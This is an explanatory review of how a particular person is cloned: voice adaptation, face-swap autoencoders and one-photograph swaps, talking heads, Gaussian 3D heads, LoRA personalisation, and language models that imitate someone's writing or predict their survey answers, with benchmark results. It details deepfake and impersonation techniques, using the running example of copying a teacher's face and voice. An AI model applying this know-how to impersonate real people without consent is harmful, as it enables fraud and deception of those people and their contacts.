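Xie and colleagues adapted F5-TTS to new speakers without changing the model, by placing four adjustable vectors in front of its input. For each speaker, the program generated several versions of a sentence and scored them on how clear the words were, how similar the voice was to the speaker's, and how closely the variation in pitch and loudness matched the reference recording. It then adjusted the vectors to favour the better versions and repeated the process 50 times. The method needs a few seconds of speech and 16 kilobytes of storage per person. For slurred speech, the similarity score rose only from 0.55 to 0.58, even though the method optimises that score directly. Listeners heard a larger difference, and their rating of the match in style rose from 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5, but the test had only 24 listeners and 20 pairs of recordings.

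## How a face is copied from photographs and video

A face-copying system has to reproduce a person's lasting features, such as the shape of the nose, while an actor's performance, a soundtrack or a set of controls supplies what changes from moment to moment.

### One encoder and two decoders

The original face swap, which the Reddit user "deepfakes" published, uses an autoencoder, an encoder and a decoder that learn together to reproduce their own input. Suppose someone wants to put the teacher's face on an actor in a film clip. They need two sets of cropped face pictures, one of the actor (A) and one of the teacher (B), which her lesson can supply. One encoder E processes both sets, but each person has a separate decoder, D_A or D_B. Training minimises two reconstruction losses:

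L_A = ‖ D_A(E(x_A)) − x_A ‖

L_B = ‖ D_B(E(x_B)) − x_B ‖

Here x_A and x_B are pictures of the actor and the teacher, and the double bars measure how far the rebuilt picture is from the original. The version in *OGAN* (2020), a paper on disrupting such swaps, sums the absolute pixel differences, weighted by a mask of the face. If a cheek pixel has a brightness of 0.7 in the photograph and 0.6 in the rebuilt picture, it adds 0.1 to the loss, while the same error in the background adds nothing. Training alternates between the two people, as *FakeTracer* (2023) describes. A picture of the actor goes through E and D_A, then a picture of the teacher goes through E and D_B.

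Neither loss involves a swap. That happens after training, when the program encodes a picture of the actor and decodes it with the teacher's decoder:

swapped face = D_B(E(x_A))

This works because the network separates what is constant about a person's face from what varies. D_B only draws the teacher, so its weights can store her constant features, such as the shape of her eyes. The encoder's output then needs to carry only what varies between her pictures, mainly head angle, expression and lighting. The same encoder processes both people's faces, so a smile tends to produce similar numbers whoever is smiling. When D_B receives the numbers for the actor's smile, it draws the teacher smiling. The program blends this face into the original frame, keeping the actor's hair, body and background, and repeats the process for the next frame.

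*Cyber Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (2023) presents this explanation as a heuristic, and the losses don't guarantee it. Both losses could be low even if the encoder used unrelated numbers for the two people, and D_B would then receive input it had never learned to decode. Sharing the encoder makes this less likely. Developers also randomly warp the training pictures, which helps the network fit a person's identity to other face shapes, according to the survey *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020).

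The main drawback is that a trained model works only for one pair of people. Its results also depend on how varied the pictures are. If the teacher faces the camera throughout a lesson, D_B can learn little about her profile from it. The swap covers only the face, so the actor's hairstyle and much of the head shape remain. DeepFaceLab, an open-source tool built on this design, can replace the whole head, but Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *GSwap* that it needs huge amounts of material and does not fill the gaps between the new head and the background naturally.

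### Swapping a face from one photograph

A system that works for anyone must take the identity as an input instead of storing it in a decoder. Most of these systems use a face-recognition network, which turns a photograph into an embedding, much as a speaker encoder does with a voice recording. The generator then receives a frame of the actor and the embedding of the teacher's photograph.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, survey the ways of combining the two. SimSwap, an influential system from 2020, uses adaptive instance normalisation. Inside the generator, a picture consists of many grids of numbers called channels, each recording how strongly some visual feature appears at each place. The generator changes every channel h as follows:

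h′ = s(e) · (h − μ) / σ + b(e)

Here μ and σ are the channel's average and spread across the picture, and a small layer computes the numbers s(e) and b(e) from the teacher's embedding e. If a channel holds 3 in one place and 5 in another, μ is 4 and σ is 1. With s = 2 and b = 10, the values become 8 and 12. The channel's overall level depends on the teacher, while the pattern across the picture, which carries the pose and expression, still comes from the actor.

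Engineers also add an identity loss to the training:

L_id = 1 − cos(R(output), R(photograph))

R is a face-recognition network and cos is the cosine similarity, also used to compare voices. If the swapped face and the photograph have a similarity of 0.6, the loss is 0.4. Other losses reward the generator for keeping the actor's pose, expression and background, which conflicts with the aim of matching the face in the photograph. As Li and colleagues point out, a program that returned the actor's frame unchanged would score almost perfectly on pose and expression without transferring any identity.

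More recent systems often remove the face from the frame and fill the gap using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The embedding guides what the model draws. These systems still suffer from what Cheng, Hyde and colleagues (2026), in *MYSTIQUE*, call identity leakage. Pictures of two people with exactly the same expression, lighting and surroundings hardly exist, so engineers usually train the generator to rebuild one photograph of a person from other photographs of the same person. During training, the picture that supplies the expression therefore already has the right jawline, and the generator can lower its error by copying it. When the generator later puts the teacher's face onto the actor, it copies the actor's jawline in the same way.

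Cheng and colleagues at Netflix and two American universities measured this leakage on computer-rendered faces whose true shape they knew. On their scale, 0 means the jawline does not follow the actor's at all and 1 means it is a copy. Six of the eight existing systems scored between 0.78 and 0.95, and the team's own system, MYSTIQUE, scored 0.34. With an ordinary face-shaped mask, MYSTIQUE would have scored 0.82, because the mask's outline reveals the shape of the face it covers. Hiding 95–99% of the picture in random square blocks during training lowered the score to 0.54. Distorting the face that supplies the expression, and sometimes replacing it with an invented person's, lowered the score to 0.33 before the engineers added lighting control.

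### How well one-photograph swaps preserve identity

Li and colleagues also built a benchmark, CASIA FaceSwapping, because most earlier tests used videos that other researchers had collected to train detectors. Some of those videos showed the same person under different labels. The new collection has 2,582 4K videos of 1,291 people, whom the survey classifies as 447 Asian, 372 African and 472 Caucasian. Each person recorded one plain video and one with varied poses, expressions or lighting.

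The benchmark has three protocols. The normal one swaps faces between 4,500 pairs of people of the same ethnicity in plain videos. The cross-ethnicity protocol uses 1,200 pairs from different groups, and the cross-attribute protocol uses 4,300 pairs in which one video is plain and the other varied. For each swapped face, a recognition network searches the source photographs for the closest match. The table gives the share of searches that found the right person, for eight of the 14 systems tested:

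| System | Normal | Cross-ethnicity | Cross-attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | 96.9% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Face-Adapter | 95.5% | 94.7% | 88.8% |
| HifiFace | 93.4% | 93.2% | 83.6% |
| SimSwap | 90.0% | 90.7% | 81.5% |
| CSCS | 88.8% | 96.9% | 87.5% |
| FaceDancer | 72.8% | 78.7% | 62.5% |
| FSGAN | 65.1% | 57.8% | 43.7% |
| DiffSwap | 15.6% | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Swapping faces between ethnic groups lowered the recognition rate for nine of the 14 systems, but only FSGAN's fell by more than three percentage points. Errors in expression rose for all 14, and some systems produced pictures with mismatched skin tones or visible seams. These figures are limited evidence of fairness. Each is an average over six combinations of groups, so results could be poor for one combination without the average showing it, and the smaller number of pairs may have made the search easier.

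Changes in pose, expression and lighting reduced accuracy more. All 14 systems recognised fewer people correctly, and FSGAN's score fell by 21 points. Using a diffusion model did not determine how well a system performed either, since both Face-Adapter and DiffSwap use one.

A face swap can also get a high recognition score and still be a poor likeness. Cheng and colleagues tested InSwapper, a swapping model from the InsightFace project. Its results had an average similarity of 0.715 to photographs of the intended person, higher than the 0.677 for a real photograph of that person. Yet it kept most of the other person's jawline, with a leak of 0.81, and human raters preferred MYSTIQUE's likeness in 98% of comparisons. Recognition networks are not very sensitive to the shape of the face, and they give higher scores to systems trained with an identity loss from the same network. InsightFace's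 first place in the benchmark may partly reflect this.

Human judgements have weaknesses too. Across all eight systems, the 42 raters chose MYSTIQUE's likeness in 90% of trials but agreed with one another only moderately. Their choices for likeness and realism matched in 87% of trials, so some may have just picked the better-looking picture.

Extra photographs of a person improve a face swap. Using 24 photographs instead of one raised MYSTIQUE's recognition score by 0.134 and brought the face shape slightly closer to the person's. Other systems, which average the embeddings of the photographs, gained between 0.059 and 0.109.

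Video adds the problem of flicker, because a program that swaps each frame separately makes slightly different errors each time. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe DreamID-V, a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that processes the frames together. To make training examples, they swapped the face in the first and last frames of a real video and had a video generator create the frames between them with the original movements. The first stage of training relied on these artificial videos and gave a close likeness but limited realism. A later stage used real recordings as the correct answer, which made the results more realistic and preserved the background better. In a test with 19 volunteers, DreamID-V scored 4.15 out of 5 for video quality, compared with 3.06 for an image swapper applied frame by frame. The two systems scored almost equally for likeness, at 3.85 and 3.78.

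### Making a photograph talk

Talking-head generation produces a video of a person speaking from a soundtrack and a photograph or video of them. The most limited form edits only the lips. Wav2Lip, a system from 2020, hides the lower half of the face in each frame of an existing video and redraws it to match new speech. A second network, already trained to detect whether lips and sound match, supplies the training loss. The rest of the video is unchanged, so a frown or a nod may fall on the wrong word.

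Another approach describes the face with a 3D morphable model, a statistical summary of many scanned faces. Li and colleagues give its formula for the shape of a face:

S = S̄ + B_id · α + B_exp · β

S̄ is the average face. B_id lists the main ways people's faces differ, B_exp lists the main ways expressions change a face, and α and β specify how much of each to add. To make the teacher's photograph talk, a program estimates her α once and keeps it fixed. For each moment, one network predicts a new β from the soundtrack and another warps the photograph to match. In face swaps, the formula lets DreamID-V combine the teacher's α with the actor's β to work out where the features of the swapped face should be.

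According to *AudioLift* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a short list of coefficients captures subtle and extreme expressions poorly and leaves out the movement of hair and headwear. Recent systems therefore generate the video directly with a diffusion model trained on large collections of footage of people talking.

AudioLift builds on one such model, StableAvatar. An encoder compresses the photograph, and a speech network called Wav2Vec2 turns the soundtrack into a series of features. The model starts with noise in place of all the frames and removes it over 30 steps. At each step, attention lets every part of each frame draw on the clean photograph, the other frames, and the sound from the same moment. A decoder then turns the result into video. Training uses flow matching, and some examples give extra weight to errors in the face or lips.

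The faces these models generate still move less expressively than real ones. *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (2025) found that systems driven by sound consistently had difficulty with facial expression and head movement, and that two of them, FLOAT and OmniAvatar, exaggerated mouth movements. A soundtrack strongly constrains how the teacher's lips move but gives little indication of when she would raise her eyebrows, and a photograph doesn't show this either. The model therefore has to rely on movements from its training data. Copying her own gestures requires video of her.

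### A head made of coloured blobs

The methods so far produce flat pictures. A 3D replica can turn its head or let the viewer move around it. Many current ones consist of thousands of Gaussians, soft coloured blobs that are densest at the centre and fade towards the edge. Each has a position, a size along three axes, a rotation, a colour and an opacity. To draw a picture, the computer projects the blobs onto the screen and blends them from front to back:

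C = Σᵢ cᵢ · αᵢ · ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

Here, cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ is its opacity at the pixel (unrelated to the α for face shape). The product is the share of light that the blobs in front let through. Suppose the front blob has a brightness of 1.0 and an opacity of 0.6, and the blob behind it has a brightness and an opacity of 0.5. The pixel's brightness is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. This calculation is fast enough to draw a head in real time.

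To animate the head, engineers attach the blobs to a mesh of small triangles in the shape of a face. The usual mesh, FLAME, has 5,023 corner points that move according to settings for shape, expression and pose. *AvatarPointillist* (2026) sets out how a blob follows its triangle:

μ′ = k · R · μ + T,  r′ = R · r,  s′ = k · s

The blob's position μ, rotation r and size s are fixed relative to the triangle. R, T and k are the triangle's current rotation, position and scale. When the jaw opens, the triangles on the chin move down and their blobs move with them. If a triangle's scale doubles, its blobs double in size and sit twice as far from its centre.

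Early versions needed video of the person, often from several cameras, and fitted the blobs to that one head. *Split and Drive* (Khan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents SpiD, which builds a head from one photograph. It estimates the shape of the head once. For each frame of a driving video, a small network estimates the expression, jaw, eyelids and gaze, the mesh moves to match, and the blobs follow. A final network sharpens the picture. The process runs in real time on a data-centre graphics chip. When SpiD reconstructed videos of the same person, its pictures were closest to the originals pixel by pixel, but its face-recognition similarity was 0.857, compared with 0.905 for an older system, GPAvatar.

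A standard mesh suits a bare face better than a ponytail or a thick beard. AvatarPointillist therefore uses a transformer to choose the number and positions of the blobs. The transformer predicts them one after another, as a voice model predicts codec tokens, with three tokens for each blob's coordinates and one for the mesh triangle it attaches to. Replacing a fixed set of mesh points with this method reduced a measure of visible difference from 0.23 to 0.15. AudioLift uses no mesh. It generates five synchronised videos of the speaker from different angles and converts each moment into a new set of blobs. Its training recordings showed people only from the front, so another model supplied examples of the backs of their heads. Jiang and colleagues aim to make the back of the head plausible rather than accurate.

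### Adapting a general generator to one person

General image and video generators can depict people in almost any setting, but they have no information about what the teacher looks like. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to control such models, including further training and extra inputs. Both can provide the teacher's likeness.

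Fine-tuning trains the generator on photographs of the person. Changing all its weights is expensive and can damage what it already does well, so engineers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They freeze each large table of weights W and add the product of two narrow tables:

W′ = W + B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, they contain 131,072 weights in total, or 0.8% as many. Training changes only A and B, using the generator's normal noise-removal loss on the person's photographs. B starts at zero, so the generator's behaviour is unchanged at first. After training, A and B form a small file that adds the likeness whenever someone loads it with the original model. The same method can train a generator to do a task. MYSTIQUE uses a LoRA to turn a general image model into a face swapper and takes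 the identity from photographs.

The generator may learn more than the face from the photographs. If the teacher wears the same green jacket in all of them, it can treat the jacket as part of her. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues removed the clothes and replaced the backgrounds in a few photographs of a person, then used them to adapt a portrait generator to that person with the fine-tuning method DreamBooth. The generator could then draw the person's head, including the hair, into every frame of another video. The head differed slightly between frames, so they used the frames to train a 3D head made of Gaussians, which smoothed out the differences.

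Reference conditioning leaves the weights alone and gives the generator pictures of the person each time. In MYSTIQUE, an encoder turns them into 256 identity tokens, from which the generator computes keys K and values V in each layer. It then updates its picture H:

H ← H + Attention(Q, K, V)

Q comes from the unfinished picture, so each part of the picture can draw on the relevant features of the reference. Other systems put the reference tokens directly into the sequence that the generator processes. *EditYourself* (2026), a paper on altering videos of people talking, notes that an encoding of the whole photograph can bring its background along, while an embedding from a face-recognition network mostly avoids this. As with voices, however, such an embedding can miss details that a likeness needs. Fine-tuning takes longer for each person but can learn from many views of them.

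### What still goes wrong

A frontal photograph shows little of the profile, and errors grow as the head turns. Guo and colleagues found that the similarity of swapped faces stayed high in frontal views but fell considerably in side views and fast movement. They added a final round of training that gives each frame a weight of roughly one divided by its similarity to the person, so a frame with a similarity of 0.4 counts about twice as much as one with 0.8. The average similarity rose from 0.631 to 0.659 and varied less between frames. SpiD has a similar weakness because it estimates the shape of the head from one picture, and it may get the shape wrong if the pose is extreme or something covers the face.

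When hands, hair or jewellery cover part of a face, the program has to decide what to replace. MYSTIQUE keeps these objects from the original frame and draws the new face around them. It also keeps the frames of glasses but redraws the eyes behind clear lenses. The result depends on finding the edge of the hand correctly, which is harder when the fingers are moving or blurred. If a talking head is made from a single photograph in which a hand covers part of the face, the model instead has to invent the hidden features.

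Teeth and the tongue are hard to copy because a photograph with closed lips does not show them and the FLAME mesh does not include them. Khan and colleagues explain that blobs in this region drift forwards and backwards, which makes the picture smear and flicker around an open mouth. SpiD places a separate sheet of 32 by 32 blobs behind the lips, moves it with the centre of the mouth, and limits its depth according to the person's lips. The sheet moves as a single piece apart from small corrections, and Khan and colleagues list better modelling of the mouth as future work.

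Lighting is hard to separate from the face. SpiD copies the light in the photograph into the replica, so a shadow on the teacher's left cheek would stay there even if she moved to a window on that side. MYSTIQUE takes the lighting from the actor's frame, which raised the match in lighting from 0.66 to 0.83. But this also gave the generator another view of the actor's face, and the jawline leak rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Cheng and colleagues brought it back to 0.34 by generating each picture twice. The first pass ignores the lighting and establishes the teacher's face shape. The program then bends the actor's face to that shape and uses it as the lighting guide for the second pass.

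In long generated videos, the face can gradually become someone else's, a problem called identity drift. Most video generators make clips of only 5 to 10 seconds, according to *LeapTalk* (2026), so a longer video is built from several clips, each starting from the end of the previous one. Any error in the face carries over into the next clip, as Lu, Sun and Zhu (2026) explain in *AsymTalker*. *EditYourself* lists the signs of drift as lost detail, overly smooth or saturated skin, and changes in facial hair. In the *THEval* tests, OmniAvatar's longer videos also took on an orange tint. Short tests miss these changes, such as the one in which Li and colleagues measured how steady swapped faces stayed over 100 frames, about three seconds. At full resolution, all 14 systems scored between 97.9% and 99.4%.

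One remedy is to let the generator refer back to the original photograph throughout. *Live Avatar* (2025) warns that this can also cause drift, because a real photograph differs slightly from the pictures the model makes, and the difference adds up as changes in colour and exposure. Lu and colleagues instead train the generator on its own imperfect output, so that it learns to continue from a flawed frame without making the flaws worse. In systems that generate picture and sound together, the voice can now be weaker than the face. *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026) reports that over long sessions with one such system, the voice drifted away from the speaker's, while the face held up as well as in competing designs.

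## How a person's manner of speaking, moving and choosing words is learned

People who know the teacher also recognise her by her rhythm, emphasis, gestures and choice of words, so a clone with the right timbre and face may still seem wrong to them. Rhythm alone can partly identify a speaker. *Speech Rhythm-Based Speaker Embeddings Extraction from Phonemes and Phoneme Duration* (2024) describes embeddings learned only from the phonemes a person says and how long each one lasts. Using these embeddings brought synthetic speech closer to the target speaker.

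The usual speaker similarity score mostly doesn't measure this. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) found that the embeddings behind the score mainly capture timbre and pitch range rather than rhythm. A clone of the teacher could therefore score well even if it paused where she never would.

### Separating emotion from the voice

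An ordinary zero-shot system copies the mood of its reference recording along with the voice. IndexTTS2, from the Chinese video platform bilibili, takes the voice from one recording, the timbre prompt, and the emotion from another, the style prompt, which may come from someone else. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues write in *IndexTTS2* that one encoder turns the timbre prompt into a list of numbers c, another turns the style prompt into a list e, and the transformer that predicts the speech receives their sum, c + e.

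This works only if e leaves out the voice of whoever recorded the style prompt. During training, a classifier learns to identify the speaker from e. Training would normally adjust the emotion encoder to make this easier, but a gradient reversal layer between the two flips the sign of the adjustment. If adding 0.02 to one of the encoder's weights would help the classifier, training subtracts 0.02 instead. The encoder therefore learns to remove whatever identifies the speaker, even as the classifier gets better at detecting it. Zhou and colleagues used 135 hours of emotional speech from 361 people for this stage, out of 55,000 hours in total.

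A user can also describe the emotion in words. A small language model assigns percentages to seven emotion categories based on the description, for example 70% anger and 30% surprise, and the system averages stored emotion vectors in those proportions.

To test the system, 12 speakers recorded three sentences in each of the seven emotions. Listeners rated the emotion in IndexTTS2's speech at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 2.74 for its predecessor. Without the special training, the rating fell to 2.82. Speaker similarity did not decline, and at 0.836 it was higher than for any of the five rival systems.

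The separation may still remove a speaker's rhythm along with her timbre, because timing helps to identify her and the encoder learns to hide who is speaking. The listening tests compared clones with recordings, so they do not show whether a friend would recognise the teacher's own way of sounding angry.

### Expressive delivery and likeness

Hu and colleagues tried to let the text determine the delivery instead of a style prompt. They trained the 1.7-billion-weight version of Qwen3-TTS further in three stages.

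The first stage, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of recordings of the same text. A language model wrote texts that called for emotion, laughter or a questioning tone. A Google speech system read each text aloud, Qwen3-TTS read it ten times, and another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked that Google's reading suited the text better. A voice-conversion program then put the better readings into 500 different voices. Training minimises

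L = −log σ( β · [ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂)] )

where y₁ is the better reading, y₂ the worse one, and ℓ(y) the logarithm of how much more probable the model now makes a reading than it did before this training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. At the start, both values of ℓ are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the model comes to give the better reading twice its original probability and the worse one half, the loss with β = 1 is 0.22.

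In the second stage, the model produces four versions of each sentence. Software scores them for expressiveness, sound quality, word accuracy and similarity to the speaker, and training favours the versions that score above the average of the four. Expressiveness and similarity count ten times as much as the other two.

The third stage deals with flat reference recordings. The model predicts the same speech twice, once from a lively reference and once from a flat one, and training moves the second prediction towards the first.

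| Model | Emotion score (0–100) | Speaker similarity, English | Listeners' similarity rating (1–5) | Listeners' naturalness rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-TTS | 18.5 | 0.72 | 4.00 | 4.15 |
| After preference training | 66.8 | 0.55 | 3.80 | 3.85 |
| After reward training | 69.6 | 0.62 | 3.95 | 4.15 |
| After training on flat references | 81.2 | 0.59 | 3.80 | 4.00 |

The emotion score probably overstates the improvement people hear. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the expressiveness reward during training, and its choices matched human listeners' in 80.1% of comparisons. Listeners' own rating of expressiveness rose only from 3.40 to 3.75. But in direct comparisons using flat references, 20 listeners preferred the final model 67.4% of the time and the original 25.7%.

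The loss of likeness also seems to be real, since listeners noticed a difference too. A lower similarity score alone might only reflect the difference between an excited voice and a calm reference. The goals of expressiveness and likeness conflict during training. When Hu and colleagues removed the expressiveness reward in a test with one speaker, similarity rose from 0.62 to 0.66 and the emotion score fell from 92.3 to 62.9.

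All the better readings in the first stage came from one Google system, and voice conversion changed their timbre while largely keeping their delivery. The teacher's clone would therefore learn that system's way of sounding alarmed. This is acceptable in an audiobook, but a replica meant for her friends would probably do better with the original model and recordings of her in several moods. The original model follows its reference recording closely, and listeners preferred the speech it produced from lively recordings to the speech it produced from flat ones by 75.7% to 19.2%.

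### Learning how a person moves

Most talking-head systems take gestures from their training data. *Avatar V* (2026), from HeyGen, a company that sells talking avatars, describes a generator that instead receives a whole reference video of the person, lasting from a few seconds to several minutes. An encoder turns the video into a long sequence of tokens, and attention in every layer lets each part of the new video draw on all of them. A longer reference video supplies more examples of how the person smiles, pauses and moves their head.

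Long references take a lot of computation to process. If the new video has G tokens, the reference has R, and every token attends to every other, each layer makes (G + R)² comparisons. That is 12.1 billion for 10,000 new tokens and 100,000 reference tokens. In HeyGen's scheme, Sparse Reference Attention, the new tokens attend to one another and to the reference, but the reference tokens don't attend to the new ones. The new tokens need G² + G · R comparisons, or 1.1 billion, and doubling the length of the reference roughly doubles that number. The reference tokens also attend to one another, which could still take a lot of computation, so the scheme leaves out pairs that don't need to interact. HeyGen describes the growth in total computation as almost linear.

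A separate motion stream represents how the mouth, face and head change over time. People move their mouths differently when they make the same sounds, but these differences affect so few pixels that ordinary training hardly rewards the network for reproducing them. Avatar V therefore predicts motion as well as the picture, and also takes motion as an input. HeyGen linked clips of the same person in different scenes, which helps the network separate the person from the room and the lighting.

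HeyGen tested the system on 70 cases from public online videos. Each case had two clips of the same person in different scenes. One clip was the reference, and the first frame and soundtrack of the other guided the new video.

| System | Face similarity | Identity rating (1–5) | Naturalness of motion (1–5) | Raters preferred Avatar V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage | 0.861 | – | – | – |
| Avatar V | 0.840 | 4.98 | 4.48 | – |
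| Kling O3 Pro | 0.838 | 4.18 | 4.21 | 69.6% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.823 | 4.84 | 4.13 | 68.9% |
| OmniHuman 1.5 | 0.732 | 4.70 | 3.59 | 85.7% |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.714 | 4.34 | 3.88 | 72.5% |

Kling almost matched Avatar V on face similarity but received the lowest identity rating, so the raters evidently responded to more than a face-recognition network measures. It is unclear whether they responded to the person's way of moving, because the tests compare complete products and do not isolate the effect of the motion stream. HeyGen used its own trained raters, with 40 to 70 comparisons per rival, and did not ask people who knew the person. In a separate test, three raters saw 18 pairs of real and generated videos and picked the real one 77.8% of the time.

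### Giving a language model one person's words

The simplest way to make a language model imitate someone is to put samples of their writing in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. For a larger archive, engineers use retrieval. A program splits the archive into passages, computes an embedding for each, and adds the passages closest to the current conversation to the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it to predict the person's real replies, often with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

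In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) combined a prompt with retrieval to imitate Wellyanto himself. His archive held 434,085 messages from six platforms, and he had written 38.9% of them. For each reply, the program retrieved 50 passages and put them in the prompt with the results of a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, needed no further training.

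Retrieval and fine-tuning copy different aspects of a person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods using ten years of a volunteer's private messages. When asked about films, the fine-tuned model gave a short, casual answer, "I'm into mysteries and sci-fi. What about you?" The retrieval model named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. Seven of the volunteer's friends ranked answers by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. They preferred the two methods combined to retrieval alone in 69.4% of comparisons, and to fine-tuning alone in 61.4%. Adding older messages improved results on automatic measures, but only up to about eight years back.

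The friends still ranked the volunteer's real answers first most often. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the artificial answers to the real ones. A stranger's approval shows that the answers suit a person of that description, which is much easier to achieve than a likeness of one particular person. In *IMPersona* (2025), the best fine-tuned model, which also had a memory of facts about the person, passed as human 44.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the best prompted model. Some of the people it fooled were close relatives. Fine-tuning on only 500 examples beat prompting.

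Wellyanto and colleagues first had ten groups of three friends play a guessing game. One friend chatted with the other two, who both claimed to be the same person, and had ten minutes to decide which of them was telling the truth. Players mentioned clues such as punctuation, typos, humour, sympathy and knowledge of football. They guessed correctly in only 17 of 30 rounds, and those who guessed wrong were still 72% confident on average.

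In a second study with 20 of Wellyanto's friends and colleagues, the players mistook the program for him in 7 of 10 rounds against a friend who was imitating him. When he himself played against the program, they chose him in 13 of 20 rounds. None of these results differs reliably from guessing. The players had to discuss set topics, such as rescuing an elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions, so they had little information to identify him by.

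Software that compares writing styles is a stricter judge. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave language models a summary of a real text and five other texts by its author, and asked for a new version in the author's style. A network trained to tell authors apart then judged whether the original and the imitation came from the same person. On pairs of human texts, the network was right 88–91% of the time. The table gives the share of imitations that it accepted, as a range across models:

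| Kind of writing | No samples of the author's writing | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Forum posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The high figures for news are weak evidence that the models copied style, because the network accepted nearly as many articles from models given no samples. Subject and format probably account for most of the match. In blogs, where personal style varies more, most imitations failed, and giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

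Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six language models available in January 2026. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with a very consistent style and gave each model three texts by the reviewer it had to imitate. An imitation counted as a success if the distance between its style embedding and the reviewer's was below the threshold that best tells real authors apart. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%, and the other three never.

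Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, and 690 when the prompt forbade copying. Two sets of real reviews by the same authors had only 58 such matches. In one near-copy, Gemini kept most of a sentence but replaced the brand name "Proctor-Silex" with "off-brand torture device". Voice clones can likewise become more similar to their samples by reproducing the sound of the microphone and the room.

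### Predicting a person's answers

Researchers also build digital twins, language models that answer questions as a particular person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since revised it with newer models. An automated interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. Park and colleagues put each transcript in the prompt of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, and had it predict the person's answers. They excluded survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

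| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers, 150 questions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, sex and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The 2024 version became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the twin's accuracy divided by people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers. It measures questionnaire answers, not whether anyone who knows the person would accept the twin. The scale is also generous, because always picking the most common answer would score 75%, compared with 87% for the interview twins when the current results are divided by 79.5%.

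The twins' accuracy depends more on facts about the person than on their manner of speaking. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy to 67.1% and left about 1,300 words. The teacher may speak that many words in ten minutes, but a lesson would reveal far less about her life and opinions than the transcripts do.

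Digital twins do less well on unfamiliar questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used twins from a public dataset, Twin-2K-500, which had each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Earlier tests of these twins looked promising. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives their accuracy as 71.7%, or about 88% of people's consistency with themselves. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, and added the comparison that had been missing:

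| Information given to the model | Accuracy (0–1) | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here measures how close an answer is, so answering 6 instead of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The 500 answers improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen with an example in which two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographic facts answer 3 for both. Twins given all the data answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off each time. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not produce clearly better results.

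Park and colleagues found more individuality in their twins than Peng and colleagues did. Park's twins, which were given interviews and survey answers, agreed with the real person on 73% of questions and with a generic simulation on 64%, while Peng's were closer to the generic model than to the person. The two studies used different models, personal data and questions, so it is uncertain why their results differ. The kind of question clearly affects accuracy. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia and Sharma (2026) predicted later answers from a Dutch survey panel. Their simulations did best on questions that most people answer alike and for people with common patterns of answers, and worst on subjective questions and rare answers.

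### What digital twins flatten

Digital twins' answers vary less than real people's. In the study by Peng and colleagues, this was true for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the real people did not, and to view technology more favourably. They were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views. Park and colleagues found that richer data narrowed the accuracy gaps between income groups and between education groups.

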